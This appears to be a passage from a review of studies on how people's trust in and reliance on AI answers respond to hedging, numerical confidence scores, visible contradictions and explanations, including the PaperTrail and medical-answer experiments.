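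Studies of numerical confidence scores from AI systems that predate today's chatbots also had mixed results. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. But in 2024, Kim and colleagues cited a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing numerical confidence improved performance on sentiment classification and question answering.

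People may also become more sceptical of a model without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a model's answers about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Time pressure may have contributed, since several participants did little editing. With so few people, the study could also have missed a modest change.

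A vague hedge can lead readers to believe in a conflict that doesn't exist. When Kim and colleagues asked participants in the medical study why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. None of these explanations was true, because the researchers had inserted the hedges at random.

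### Contradictions that readers can see

In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true. People followed these wrong answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. The contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in ways that affected people's choices. Still, Kim and colleagues report that a smaller study by Si and colleagues had a similar result.

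A preliminary study with 16 people showed how a contradiction could help. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car model appeared in 2008 and later changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed, checked individual facts over three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. But in the first set of tasks, ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants submitted its wrong answer in 9 of them.

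These readers had to find the contradictions themselves. An explicit notice would be easier to see, but people might learn to ignore notices if many were false alarms. Many would be false alarms with the models that He and colleagues told to look for conflicts. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answers with a justified notice, a false one or none. They would need to count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, and run the test long enough for people to get used to the notices.

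### Model readers and newer models

Studies that use another language model as the reader, such as Hase and Potts's, can't replace these experiments. A person usually has to decide whether to accept a single answer, not predict the answer to a changed question, and may be swayed by an explanation's length or tone. Results don't carry over reliably even between model readers, since Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kind of explanation helped weak models and misled strong ones.

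Much of the human evidence on hedging comes from older systems. The medical answers date from July 2023, and two of the three models that Steyvers and colleagues used are from the same period. The experiments with R1 and GPT-5 studied visible reasoning, so they don't show whether the hedging results still hold. Their findings on explanations only partly match those of Kim and colleagues' 2025 study. As in that study, one-sided arguments for R1's answers made people accept more right answers and perhaps slightly more wrong ones, but R1's full reasoning increased acceptance only of right answers.

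Models have become more accurate since 2023, which changes the value of hedging, though people's reactions to a phrase such as "It's not clear" may not have changed much. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and hedges every answer with an impersonal phrase like this. If people responded as they did in the medical study, the hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because nearly all the hedged answers would be correct.
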